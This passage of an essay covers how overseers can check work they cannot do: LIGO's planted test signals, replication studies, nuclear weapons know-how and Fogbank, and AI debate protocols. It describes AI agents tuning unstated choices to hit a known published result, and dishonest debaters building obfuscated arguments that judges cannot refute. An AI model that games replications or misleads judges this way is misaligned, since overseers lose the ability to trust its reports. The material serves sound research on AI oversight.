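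In September 2010 the analysts were alerted to a much clearer signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) gives its false alarm rate as one in 7,000 years and reports no sign of an instrumental cause. After six months of work, the teams had written a discovery paper, and in March 2011 they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. The director of the LIGO laboratory then opened an envelope and told them that the signal was fake.

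The analysts thought the signal came from a pair of black holes, when the organisers had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star, and they placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Bugs in the software that planted the signal caused both mistakes, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. People who write tests for overseers can also get the answer key wrong.

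The practice helped when a real wave arrived on 14 September 2015. The team first made sure that nobody had planted the signal, then started from the 2010 checklist. Kanner and Weinstein recall that the first few days were surprisingly calm. Weber was right that gravitational waves exist, though hardly anyone thinks he detected them.

Planted signals have limits as a test of overseers. The organisers built the 2010 signal from a theory the analysts already accepted, so finding it showed that they could recognise what they expected. Collins adds that even with planted data, the analysts still had to agree on many assumptions that no calculation could prove. The tests also stayed blind only because people obeyed the rules, since any member could have opened the data channels that held the evidence. If an AI system helps with the checking, the organisers would be wise to keep the answers where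 it cannot find them.

They also need to keep good records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed LIGO's old data and found what looked like a collision of two neutron stars in June 2007. Their program estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong less than once in a billion years. The candidate turned out to be another planted signal, badly made and missing from every list. The statistical test had correctly ruled out noise, but it could not distinguish a real wave from a planted one.

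### Missing instructions and missing skill

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives an idea of how much published methods leave out. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes the project's attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply. Reviewers approved the new protocols in advance, yet 67% needed changes once laboratory work began, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

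For the positive effects originally reported in those 50 experiments, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the repeats. Missing know-how may explain some of this drop, because the teams often had to fill gaps in the methods. But the original papers may also have exaggerated their effects, and the project's results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

Psychologists have often defended a result that failed to replicate by saying that the second team lacked skill. Mindwise's *A flair for science* quotes Jacob Jolij, who stimulates people's brains with magnetic pulses, on the tacit knowledge needed to handle subjects and position the magnetic coil. He warns against accepting a failed replication too quickly. His caution is reasonable for a difficult technique, but if scientists can blame a lack of skill after every failure, no failure will ever count against the original result.

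Many Labs 5 (Ebersole et al., 2020) tested the excuse. The researchers chose ten psychology studies from an earlier replication project. The original authors had raised concerns about the design of each replication before it began, and nine of the ten replications had found no statistically significant effect. The researchers revised the protocols, had experts formally review them, and ran the old and revised versions in several laboratories. The median study had about 1,280 participants.

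If poor protocols had caused the failures, the revised ones should have produced much larger effects. The researchers measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Expert advice barely changed the median effect, which was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

The experts could pass on only what they could write down, and nobody worked beside the new teams as Checkhov had in Glasgow. So a defender could still say that the original psychologists had some skill they could not describe. But those psychologists had named what they thought was wrong with the replications, and fixing those things did not bring the effects back. *Replication after Collins* (2026), an ethnography by Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, reports that replication still makes psychologists think about the role of skill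 and about what counts as the same experiment.

### AI agents as replicators

AI agents can now attempt many replications that would take people too long, at least where the research runs entirely on computers, but they face the same problem of missing instructions. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a paper as a compressed record of research that has lost some of the information. It uses a collection of 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, and trains an agent called Faraday to replicate such work. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a coding model with perhaps 180 times as many parameters. The two together did better than the large model alone, which suggests that filling the gaps in a paper is a separate skill from writing the code.

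*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports the most informative experiment, because it tested how agents perform when they receive the information that papers leave out. The experiment replaced the usual paper with a package containing the reasoning, complete code and specifications, the raw results behind each claim, and a record of the approaches that had failed. On tasks from two existing benchmarks, agents given the package answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%. Their success rate at reproducing the work rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%.

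The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them directly is risky, and some of the remaining failures may have come from limits on computing or time. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a fuller record conveys facts more easily than know-how. Even with the package, more than a third of the attempts failed, although human scientists had already done and published the research. A failure by an AI agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper, unless the agent has succeeded on similar papers whose results are known to hold.

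The reason for a failure also matters, because an agent that pursued the wrong goal has not tested the paper. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a set of astrophysics replication tasks, includes a scoring guide that rates an agent's understanding of the task separately from the quality of its execution. A success can also mislead. An agent that knows the published figure may keep adjusting whatever the paper left unspecified until it gets that figure, much as Weber's critics suspected him of trying one threshold after another. To prevent this, the organisers can hide the figure until the agent has committed to a method.

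### When a human laboratory cannot repeat an AI's result

Suppose an AI system reports that an unusual treatment doubles a catalyst's output, and a competent chemistry laboratory tries the treatment and sees no change. If a doubled output is easy to measure, the laboratory, like the laser builders, knows that its own catalyst hasn't worked, but not yet whether anyone else's would. If the effect is faint and people dispute how to measure it, the laboratory is closer to Weber's critics, and it should first show that it can detect an effect of that size in a catalyst already known to have one.

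The next step is to let the AI teach by watching the work, asking for changes and predicting what each will do, as Checkhov did. Before the next attempt, it should name the conditions that matter, so that people can test its explanation for the failure, as Many Labs 5 tested the psychologists' objections. An explanation that the AI gives only after each new failure deserves much less weight.

The chemists might learn the AI's mistake along with its method, for example by picking up a way of taking readings that favours the treated samples. A third party can guard against this by giving them coded samples, some treated and some not, and asking which are which. If they can tell the samples apart only after the teaching, they were probably missing know-how. If they still cannot after long and careful instruction, error becomes the better explanation, though the AI may have tacit knowledge that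 it cannot convey.

If another copy of the same model redoes the work and gets the same result, that rules out some random slips, but it is weak evidence that the result is true. The copy is likely to repeat any mistake that came from the habits and blind spots it shares with the original. Fong and colleagues left out one of LIGO's two detectors at the Washington site for a similar reason. The two stood side by side and shared a vacuum system, so the same disturbance could affect both.

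Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of the same method. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, of a pattern of dots that biologists saw in cells through several kinds of microscope. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if instruments that work so differently all produced the same false pattern. Similarly, a different AI model is a better check than a copy of the original, though it may have learned the same errors from similar training data. A physical measurement is usually better still.

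A copy of the model provides much more useful evidence when it fails to replicate a result than when it succeeds. It has all the original's know-how (in the formula, its q is close to 1), so if it has the same tools and information and still fails repeatedly, lack of skill does not explain the failure. A human laboratory's success is strong evidence because the laboratory is unlikely to share the model's mistakes, but its failure may show only that it has not learned the technique. An overseer should therefore ask for both kinds of replication, and ask for the copy's attempt early, because it is possible only while the developer still keeps the model that did the work.

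## Can a field lose its know-how?

A developer that deletes an old AI model may lose the only system able to repeat that model's work. Human fields face a similar loss when skilled people retire before anyone has learned from them. Sociologists have studied this most closely among American designers of nuclear weapons, who learned their trade through full tests until the country stopped testing in 1992. Fialka's Wall Street Journal article *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* reported that 42 of John Richter's warheads had been tested by the time he retired from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, compared with 45 tested by China in all.

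In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that, contrary to what most people assume, an invention can be undone unless the knowledge behind it has been written down and copied widely. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, and it is lost if no new generation practises it. People who tried to recover it later would have to rediscover much of it, and might not know whether they had recovered the old skill or invented a different one. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned how Stone Age people shaped flint, for example, but they can't watch a Stone Age toolmaker to check. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in the essay collection *Knowing Machines*.

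### What later programmes had to reinvent

The wartime scientists at Los Alamos understood the physics well from the start and expected the rest to be fairly easy. In 1942 the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was practical and needed metallurgists and engineers as well as physicists.

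The Soviet atomic bomb project suggests that written facts are not enough to pass on know-how. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the first American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than building the original. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, at first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and recalled that the team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

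The British also had first-hand experience, as more than 20 of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them later helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could avoid repeating the work. Britain still took five years. The scientists could describe the finished object, but they often didn't know how to make its parts because they hadn't worked on every aspect of the project. They ended up changing the design they had meant to copy. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China, and it too needed several years to master it.

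Buying equipment did not remove the difficulty either. Iraq bought many machines and computer programs of the kinds earlier teams had to develop themselves, but it had no working weapon by 1991. The programme was short of skilled people, and an Israeli air raid had set it back.

This history is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. Most of these countries also had to build an industry to produce the materials, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can separate the time this took from the time spent on design. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill passes only through personal contact. Three of the four countries that later moved on to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the Americans had. A description evidently helped later teams avoid some dead ends and showed them that the job was possible,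 but they still had to do most of the practical work.

### What designers meant by judgement

The study's interviews are more relevant to AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly 50 current and former members of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers relied on large simulation programs called codes. The codes had to simplify well-established physics, so the designers adjusted them to fit the results of earlier tests. They would not use a new code until it could reproduce those results.

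Designers used the word "judgement" for their sense of what would work and which parts of a code's output they could trust. One of them tried to write this down in a secret textbook but gave up, explaining that the knowledge was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned it by working beside senior designers and seeing how their own predictions turned out. They needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

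A code that reproduces every past test can still be wrong, because a test mostly measures the combined result of many processes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that processes X and Y together produce a result of 100. Code A attributes 80 to X and 20 to Y, while code B attributes 50 to each, so both match the test. If ageing later halves the effect of X, code A predicts 60 and code B predicts 75, and the old result does not show which is right. One designer said that a model may look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, "and you don't know what those circumstances are".

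Many designers feared that their successors would keep using the codes without the judgement to know when the codes fail. A code's output looks just as detailed when an inexperienced person runs it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore, the rival laboratory in California. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, he recalls a senior designer who compared novices with a code to drunk drivers, because both greatly overestimate their judgement.

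The designers had seen something like this before. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in testing that lasted three years. Older staff remembered that people came to rely more on the codes during the pause, and that younger staff trusted the codes most once senior colleagues had left. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated some effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons.

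So confidence had risen even though nobody had run the tests that could justify it. The episode does not show that the designers who left would have caught the mistake. Many of the people who recalled it also had an interest in opposing a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this possible bias seriously, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs, did not deny it either.

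At a 1993 meeting at Los Alamos, one participant raised a worry besides skill, predicting that plenty of people would be willing to vouch for untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please somebody in Washington.

People who oversee AI could easily make the same mistake as the designers' successors. A program that checks an AI's work may have matched human experts' verdicts on every past case, but its verdicts will be just as definite on cases unlike any of those. Someone who has never seen the program fail has little idea which verdicts to doubt, and an overseer who could once tell may lose that ability by relying on AI.

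MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense. Unlike the first team, anyone starting again would know that the task was possible. They could also borrow skills from related industries, and might manage with a cruder weapon that took less skill to build. So after a gap of perhaps two generations, redeveloping the weapons would be slow and expensive but not impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that countries might accidentally lose much of the knowledge if they kept their weapons but stopped testing them.

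### What replaced the tests

The American laboratories had long argued that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests, but Congress imposed a moratorium on testing in 1992. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to argue their case against three physicists who favoured a ban. By Gusterson's account the meeting went badly for the directors, and on the second afternoon one of them offered to find a way to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories could keep the same level of resources. The programme that followed, called stockpile stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and had grown to more than $8 billion by 2015.

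*Representing Time*, McNamara's (2002) ethnography of Los Alamos, lists the methods that replaced full tests. Staff run computer simulations and partial experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They also inspect and test ageing parts, and consult the archive of past tests. These methods can correct one another. An experiment may show that a simulation is wrong about one stage of the process, and an inspection may show that a part has aged in a way nobody simulated. But none of these methods tests the whole weapon at once.

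Full tests had also been a way of training people. McNamara describes novices learning the work by helping to design a device, prepare it and test it, which could take up to five years. The laboratories usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years, so there was always another one to design. Their confidence came from designers who kept trying new things and getting them right, rather than from testing the same design many times and counting the failures. After 1992 the staff still had to vouch for the weapons every year, although the weapons were growing older and new designers could no longer prove themselves through full tests. "Nobody majors in nuclear weapons in college," Gibson (2026) writes in *Transforming learning*, an article about how Los Alamos now teaches its staff. Universities could not fill the gap because much of the knowledge is secret.

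Designers told Gusterson they were confident in the untested weapons because the new experiments and the simulations converged, and because the designers largely agreed with one another. Convergence is good evidence if the experiments could have shown the simulations to be wrong, and sometimes they did. According to a 2012 government report, a giant laser built for the programme was not producing the energy that the codes predicted. The discrepancy was embarrassing, but it gave the staff reason not to trust the codes on that point.

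Agreement among designers is weaker evidence, because people who learned from the same codes and archive may share the same mistakes. Gusterson was struck that a laboratory that had called testing essential could agree within a decade that it was not. In 2009 a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing quoted a congressional commission as calling stewardship "remarkably successful". The programme had clearly improved the science and trained new people, but nobody had done the full test that would show whether their judgements about the weapons were right.

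Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer who had supported a test ban, wanted to rely less on judgement by replacing ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had passed tests. The laboratories instead let the weapons change as they refurbished them, and relied on their staff to judge whether each change was safe. People who oversee AI can similarly keep a system close to its tested version and uses, or they can allow changes and trust someone's judgement that the old results still apply.

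### An objection from inside Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, objects that the knowledge was always spread over many specialities, not held only by the designers, and that after 1992 it changed rather than vanished. Designers had fewer chances to practise their old skills, but the new programme gave more work to people who ran simulations, carried out partial experiments or studied how materials age.

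Sims uses the term "transactional knowledge" for what lets groups test each other's claims when they can't do each other's work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews seem to include a good example. When factory workers found a nick or scratch on a part, they sent a report to the designers, who could judge whether it mattered even though they couldn't have made the part. In the late 1980s the designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Workers who send so many reports have a good chance to learn what to ask and which answers to doubt. Similarly, an experimenter who could never write a simulation can ask its author to predict a measurement, then check the prediction by taking the measurement.

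This is encouraging for the oversight of AI, because it describes people successfully judging work they could not do. But each group has its own skill, and evidence that the other group did not supply. The experimenter can catch a programmer's mistake because the measurement does not come from the simulation. If the experimenter needed the simulation to interpret the measurement, the two could question each other carefully and still agree on a wrong answer.

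Sims gives the better account of everyday competence. A large organisation can keep much of its knowledge after its star designers leave, and it can learn things from new methods that the old tests did not show. MacKenzie and Spinardi were more concerned with the rarer ability to notice when the methods everyone uses are about to fail. An organisation could lose this ability with hardly any change in its daily work. Colleagues also find it hard to check one another's claims to have it, now that there are no full tests to expose the people who lack it. Their worry therefore remains strongest for changes unlike anything in the archive.

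### Fogbank

Kidder's plan assumed that people could go on making exact copies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American weapons, made a similar assumption about a material code-named Fogbank, whose composition and use are secret. In 2000 the NNSA decided to make more Fogbank to refurbish an old type of warhead. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later investigated what went wrong. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the only part of the old facilities that remained was a small pilot plant.

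The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute. GAO found that it did none of these properly. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003 because the money went to other programmes, and when it resumed in 2004, the staff did less than planned. The NNSA gave up on the substitute partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. The NNSA was also sure it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before, although its review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

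In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million. Of this, $22 million was spent on the problems with Fogbank, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

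A Los Alamos journal published an explanation in 2009, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can*, staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their version came out purer than the original. Fogbank needed the old level of impurity to work as intended, so they changed the process to make the new material just as impure.

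The original makers do not seem to have noticed that the impurity mattered. Their success showed that the process worked, but not that they understood why. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, like the reason for the metal frame that held the laser's capacitor. The new staff did what might seem a better job, but the result was worse. Similarly, if an AI finds a method by trial and error, an engineer or a later AI model might remove a step that looks like a flaw without knowing that the method depends on it.

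In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge. It said that it had never forgotten the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting up a complicated process, which retirements had made worse. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if having a recipe is different from knowing how to use it. GAO also put much of the blame on management, pointing out that the new plant and the first warhead were both about a year late. With an extra year to practise, the staff might have discovered that the impurity mattered before it caused any delay.

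More thorough instructions from the original makers would probably not have helped with the impurity, since people rarely write down a fact they don't know matters. But detailed records can be useful in ways their writers did not foresee. A log of suppliers, cleaning steps and chemical analyses could have helped later staff compare the old material with the new. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it still learns from the records of Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant whose staff documented every process in detail. Developers who want to preserve an AI's work should keep its raw logs, inputs and samples as well as its summary of what was important.

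Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, sees the case as evidence that existing programmes can maintain the old weapons. Others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new designs. The recovery supports Sims's view that an organisation can rebuild knowledge after its experts leave. By 2007 computer models had improved enough for the NNSA to reconsider the substitute, which it could not properly assess in 2000. But the staff discovered the problem with the impurity only after the new batches had gone wrong.

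### Fields that never had experts

The people who restored Fogbank had lost their experts, but they still had some records, a pilot plant and a proven material to match. They also knew that somebody had once made it. This helped them recognise that the new batches were wrong and look for the cause. Weapons designers can likewise check a new code against old tests, and archaeologists can compare their flint tools with ancient ones.

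People overseeing a skill that only an AI has ever had would start with none of these things. Suppose an AI system invents a way of running a regional power grid that no engineer could have devised. Its overseers would have no older grid of the same kind, no tests chosen by people who had seen such grids fail, and no retired engineers to consult. If a later version left out a step that mattered as much as Fogbank's impurity, they might have nothing to compare it with and might not recognise the first signs of trouble.

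Developers can start building an archive while the work is new. They can keep the model and its logs, and try many unusual cases while mistakes still do little harm. At first, though, the archive would contain only the situations that somebody had thought to try.

Transactional knowledge would be harder to create, because it requires several groups, each with its own skills and evidence. Engineers could contribute what they know about cables and generators, but only AI systems would have the skill to run the grid in the new way. Two such systems could critique each other's claims in front of a person, who would then have to decide which system to believe.

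## Can debate between AIs make up for what the judge does not know?

A patient whose two doctors disagree about an operation has to choose between them without knowing enough medicine to tell who is right. Debate deliberately puts the overseer of an AI system in a similar position, in the hope that the two sides' arguments will reveal enough for the overseer to decide correctly.

### Choosing between two experts

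In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their track records, signs of their interests or biases, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), and the agreement of other experts. Several of these are much less useful when both experts are AI systems.

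Goldman used Bayes' rule to show when agreement counts. If expert X believes a claim H, learning that Y also believes it is further evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's devoted followers believe whatever the guru believes. The probability that they agree with the guru is therefore 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so even a thousand followers add no evidence. Goldman called such followers intellectual clones of their leader, and copies of an AI model are nearly clones in the literal sense.

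Credentials come from examiners who have mastered a field, so nobody can credential a system in a skill that no person has. Evidence of bias helps mainly when one expert is more biased than the other. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But the two AIs in a debate are often copies of one model with the same incentive to win, so the judge has no reason to suspect one more than the other.

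Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Today only someone with special knowledge can tell whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice cannot tell what. The same reasoning applies to AI systems wherever the outcomes eventually become visible. But two copies of a model have the same record, so it cannot help a judge choose between them in a debate. A record also shows only how reliable a system usually is, so a system with a good record could still be wrong in a particular case.

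The judge is left with the arguments themselves. Goldman called a statement esoteric if only experts can assess it and exoteric if a novice can. Much of what experts say in support of their views is esoteric. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman considered a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He was more wary of treating quick, smooth answers as a sign of expertise, since a coached witness can look better informed than they are. The same concern applies to language models, which write smoothly whether or not they are right.

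Goldman also set aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists and billiards players, and focused on people who know many truths about a subject. He admitted that the boundary is not sharp, because intellectual work takes know-how too. His account is therefore least complete for know-how, the kind of expertise that matters most here.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that Goldman and his successors had good reasons to have novices assess the experts instead of the disputed issue, since training gives experts such an advantage on the issue. Debate takes the less promising route of having the novice assess the issue, but it tries to break the issue into pieces until one is small enough for a novice to judge.

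### How a debate narrows a question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the developer uses the verdicts as rewards in training. After training, users can get an answer without a debate.

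In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. The debate follows a single line through what could be an enormous tree of arguments, without listing all the merits of each place.

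The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

A debate can narrow a huge dispute quickly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, and Bob thinks she is lying. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these figures must be false, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, and after 100 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to confirm at each split that Alice's figures add up, and then check that last number.

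Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows fairly slowly with the size of the question. If each side makes one statement, Alice wins on question q when she has a statement that survives every reply:

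there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A judge who checks a single system's answer, with no opponent, can handle only the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

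The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies H. Irving and colleagues described it as an analogy and did not expect real systems to achieve as much. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption about the judge, because a person may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong, and somebody has to supply both rates for each application.

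### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tricks. For example, if an AI debater exploits an ambiguous word, its opponent can question a copy of the debater that was saved when it used the word and doesn't know what was said afterwards. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on so many plausible steps that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the faulty one.

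To build such an argument, the dishonest debater supports the false answer with two claims, chosen so that one of them must be false but neither side knows which. Each of these rests on two more claims, chosen in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, and one is false. The honest debater is certain that the answer is wrong, but can only say that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Narrowing the debate down to the false claim fails because the honest debater would have to guess correctly, ten times in a row, which half contains it.

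Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge has a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of finding the false step. If all 20 steps turn out to be true, the odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. To have a 50% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because a correct argument may also have 1,000 steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong without saying which. To the judge, that debate looks nearly the same as one in which the argument is flawed.

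Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can show that it is not prime without finding its factors, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably choosing the right one would amount to factoring the number. A judge could learn to spot this trick because factoring is well known to be hard. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which were also long. Two honest arguments had reached around 30 claims each with less than half of their reasoning laid out.

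Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Two attempts at a repair

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses how it relates to this problem. The debaters write out the whole argument instead of splitting it as they go. An honest debater can then go through all 1,000 steps and name the false one, and the judge rules on only that step. The honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation even if its opponent has vastly more.

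Writing everything out takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes software. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This is feasible for an argument of 1,000 steps, but not for one that would have to go through 10³⁰ numbers.

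Their own protocol, first published in 2025, keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. With 1,000 claims, he could give each a probability of 99.9%. Those probabilities allow for one false claim, so they do not establish Alice's answer, and she cannot show that any one of them is badly wrong.

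Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can win against her on average. For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A correct argument whose 1,000 steps all have to hold is not stable, so Alice loses even though she is honest. She may do better defending a program with many overlapping tests, because Bob can doubt each test a little and still have to accept that together they make a serious fault unlikely.

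The protocol errs on the side of safety, which is sensible when a developer is training a system that might be dishonest. But if much of the work that only AI can do depends on long chains of delicate steps, the judge will have to reject a lot of good work. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

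Both protocols are about winning debates, but a developer would need to show more than that before relying on the resulting system. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that the sketch needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward and makes assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Training has to end up near the strategies that the theorems describe, and the model has to try good strategies often enough for training to reinforce them. Prover-estimator debate helps with obfuscated arguments, but it does not show that the other assumptions hold. It also assumes that people can judge the claims at the bottom of the argument.

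### Where the narrowing ends

A debate has to end in a claim that a non-expert judge can check, which Goldman calls exoteric. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this might happen when one AI reviews another's code. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer objects to one that uses a library of ready-made code. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

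Other disputes can be settled by experiment. In the sapphire case, if two debaters had disagreed about whether the thread was draining energy from the crystal, one could have proposed testing a shorter thread. The judge could read the result without a feel for threads, but somebody would need enough skill to do the experiment. If the Glasgow group had tried a short thread with too little grease, they might have seen no improvement, and the honest debater would have lost. Before the experiment, both debaters should therefore predict the result and say which conditions matter. Even then, the experiment may take longer than the judge can wait.

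Sometimes an expert cannot explain a judgment beyond saying "this looks wrong". An experienced weapons designer might distrust a simulation because its output resembled others that had misled him. An opponent can reply with equal confidence that the output looks fine, and a judge who has never seen those earlier cases has nothing to check. Splitting the claim further does not help, because the designer cannot state his distrust as a set of smaller claims.

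Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. An expert may trust a concept from long experience without being able to derive it from simpler principles. In a debate, the expert has to find another argument that the judge can follow. That argument may be long and unfamiliar, and the expert may not be able to spot a mistake in it. Tacit knowledge can therefore bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments, even when the debater is honest.

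Debate is better at bringing out knowledge that an expert could state but does not think to mention, one of the kinds Collins described. If one debater left out a detail like the length of the laser's lead, an opponent who knew it mattered would have good reason to bring it up.

When a debater appeals to intuition, the judge can ask for testable predictions like the ones Checkhov made in Glasgow. If the debater cannot offer any, the judge can still check how often its earlier hunches proved right. That track record is useful evidence, but the judge could have had it without a debate.

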